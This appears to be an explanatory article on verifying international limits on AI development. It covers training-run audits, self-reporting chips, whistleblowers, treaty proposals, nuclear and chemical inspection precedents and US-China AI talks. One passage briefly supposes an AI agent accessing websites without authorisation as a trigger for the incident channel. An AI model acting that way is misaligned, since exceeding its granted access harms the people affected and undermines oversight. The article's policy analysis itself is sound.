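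Inspectors could check a developer's account of a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would store the data, the program and saved versions of the model, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen segments on chips they trust. Repeating 20 of a run's 1,000 segments, or 2% of the computation, would expose cheating with about 96% probability if 15% of the segments were false, but with only 18% probability if 1% were false. Chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors would have to tell rounding errors from fraud.

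#### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could record the programs it runs and sign the record with a secret key that its owner cannot read. Inspectors would check the signature instead of visiting the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such signed records as one option.

A government with the chip in its own laboratory could take it apart and try to extract the key. New designs would take years to replace the millions of chips already in use. A country would also have to trust that the security feature does only what the manufacturer claims. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip the company sold there. Beijing would probably refuse a monitoring feature that only an American company could inspect, so both countries would have to examine the design and sample the finished chips.

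#### Inspectors and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as a secret site or the real purpose of an experiment. Suppose 1,000 people know about a hidden project, and each has a 0.3% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 95%. If AI does most of the research and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 14%. Automating research would therefore weaken whistleblowing, which is one of the best ways to discover secret projects of this kind.

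Reporting violations is also far more dangerous in some countries than in others. An agreement could offer whistleblowers asylum or rewards, but a government might treat this as an invitation to spy. Foreign inspectors raise a similar concern, because a team with the access METR has at Anthropic would see many of the secrets the developer is trying to keep from rivals.

### Why recursive self-improvement is harder to verify

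These methods work best for large training runs, but much of the progress in AI comes from smaller experiments. The computing power for one run of 10^26 operations is enough for a thousand experiments of 10^23, each of which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three days. A treaty that covered only runs above 10^26 operations would exclude all of these experiments, even if together they produced a much better way to train the next model.

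Better algorithms also leave little physical evidence. A new training method might consist of a few hundred lines of code, which a developer could send abroad in a second. Inspectors might notice it only when a later model performed better than they would expect from its computing power.

It is also hard to recognise when AI is being used for AI research. A request to make a training program run faster could come from Anthropic's own researchers, a university or a weather service. Inspectors could read the requests and ask who sent them, but they would then see the developer's research plans. With less access, they might be able to tell only that a model had been used heavily.

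A treaty that limited the pace of progress would depend on an even less certain measurement. If China and the United States each estimated the other's pace with a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, they could argue indefinitely about whether either had exceeded a limit of twice the earlier rate.

A waiting period would be somewhat easier to verify. Inspectors could require developers to keep each new model on monitored computers, disconnected from the research cluster, until the wait ends. They would then have to check that the computers stay disconnected, but not judge the purpose of every request to the model. A secret copy of the weights would still defeat this. Limits on the total computing power for research would leave fewer chips for small experiments as well as large runs, but better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, as they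 would any cap on computing.

Earlier arms treaties had the same problem. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Both superpowers then tested underground. SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that Amodei takes as a model for his speed limit, had a similar result. Its first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which they could not. Each side then added warheads. A treaty that limited only large training runs might similarly push developers towards work on algorithms and small experiments. Such a treaty would still be worthwhile if large runs were the greater danger.

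### Proposed treaties and agencies

Amodei's third step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei described this limit as just at the edge of what is possible. In his second essay, Amodei rejects a pause and wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

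The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a much stricter agreement. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop dangerous advances in AI until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The draft would cap the number of operations used in training and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

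To address the weakness of limits on training alone, the draft would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban would cover research that makes the agreement harder to verify, possibly including ways of training a large model across many small, scattered sites. But a ban on research requires governments to decide which ideas are dangerous and to stop scientists from pursuing them in private. The team proposes legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, and concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

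Other proposals would set limits that are easier to observe. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries cap the electrical capacity of new data centres, because recursive self-improvement needs huge amounts of computing power. Buildings and power lines are easy to count, but a country could double its computing power within the cap by replacing old chips with new ones that did twice as much work with the same electricity. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* imagines an emergency deal that governments negotiate in two to four weeks. The deal might restrict the largest data centres for about three months while negotiators worked on a better agreement.

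| Proposal | What it would limit | Easiest part to verify | Hardest part to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's third step | Four levels, from AI-assisted biological weapons to all development | A full pause in large training runs | The rate of self-improvement |
| The institute's draft | Large-scale training and dangerous research | The number and use of chips | Secret research on algorithms |
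| Cap on new data centres | Electrical capacity | Construction of large sites | What the computers are doing |
| Emergency deal | The largest data centres, for about three months | Which sites are large enough to count | Work that moves to smaller sites |

#### An agency modelled on nuclear or chemical inspection

A treaty could make a permanent international body responsible for verification. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had expressed support for an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

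The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and for the most directly usable material it aims to detect a diversion of that size within about a month. An AI agency would need similar figures for how much undeclared computing is dangerous and how quickly inspectors must find it, and both would change as algorithms improved. The comparison also fits chips much better than models, because copying a model's weights, unlike taking plutonium from a store, leaves nothing missing.

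Nuclear inspectors have missed undeclared programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected its declared sites. The agency then gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful precedent for protecting trade secrets during inspections. Its inspectors visit civilian factories, and the owners may cover equipment or limit access if they can still show that they make no weapons. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention, and in its first 25 years no member used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another. An AI agency with excellent inspectors could still fail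 if governments were unwilling to confront a violator.

Biological weapons may be the closest comparison for research on algorithms, since a small laboratory can do legitimate and prohibited work with the same equipment. The convention that bans these weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. The lowest level of Amodei's plan, a ban on AI help with biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on because it would put neither country at much of a disadvantage in the AI race, but it could still be hard to verify.

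### Where diplomacy stands

Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's plan within days. The foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI industry. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". China Daily's criticism is fair to the plan's second step, which covers only companies in democratic countries, but not to the third, which is about coordination with China.

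Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made a stronger objection, reprinted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. He pointed out that Amodei says pacing will ultimately need China's cooperation but also wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Amodei could answer that chip controls buy time to negotiate. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, makes that argument and says a longer lead would also strengthen the American position in talks. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably reply that an agreement to slow down under those conditions would preserve China's disadvantage.

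When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on something more modest, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. In the passages on AI, both governments promised an exchange of views and a channel, but neither inspections nor limits on development. InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

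Those details will determine how useful the channel is. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face could have fit Triolo's description, but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might not know about an incident it had to report.

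The same article quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the summit's limited results may be about as much as current relations allow. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still considers the talks useful for building confidence.

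The dialogue was also part of a wider trade package. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two governments had agreed to extend their trade truce by two months, from 10 November to January 2027. A new dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore disrupt the AI talks before they produce anything.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control. Both governments had scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest, but it is unclear whether it took place.

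Testing methods are a sensible place to start, because each country can improve its own tests without trusting the other's results. The Institute for Progress recommends also using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. For example, the two countries could build a network tap together and let each side's engineers try to defeat it. Neither government would have to slow down first, and both would learn whether the device could support an agreement if they later wanted one.
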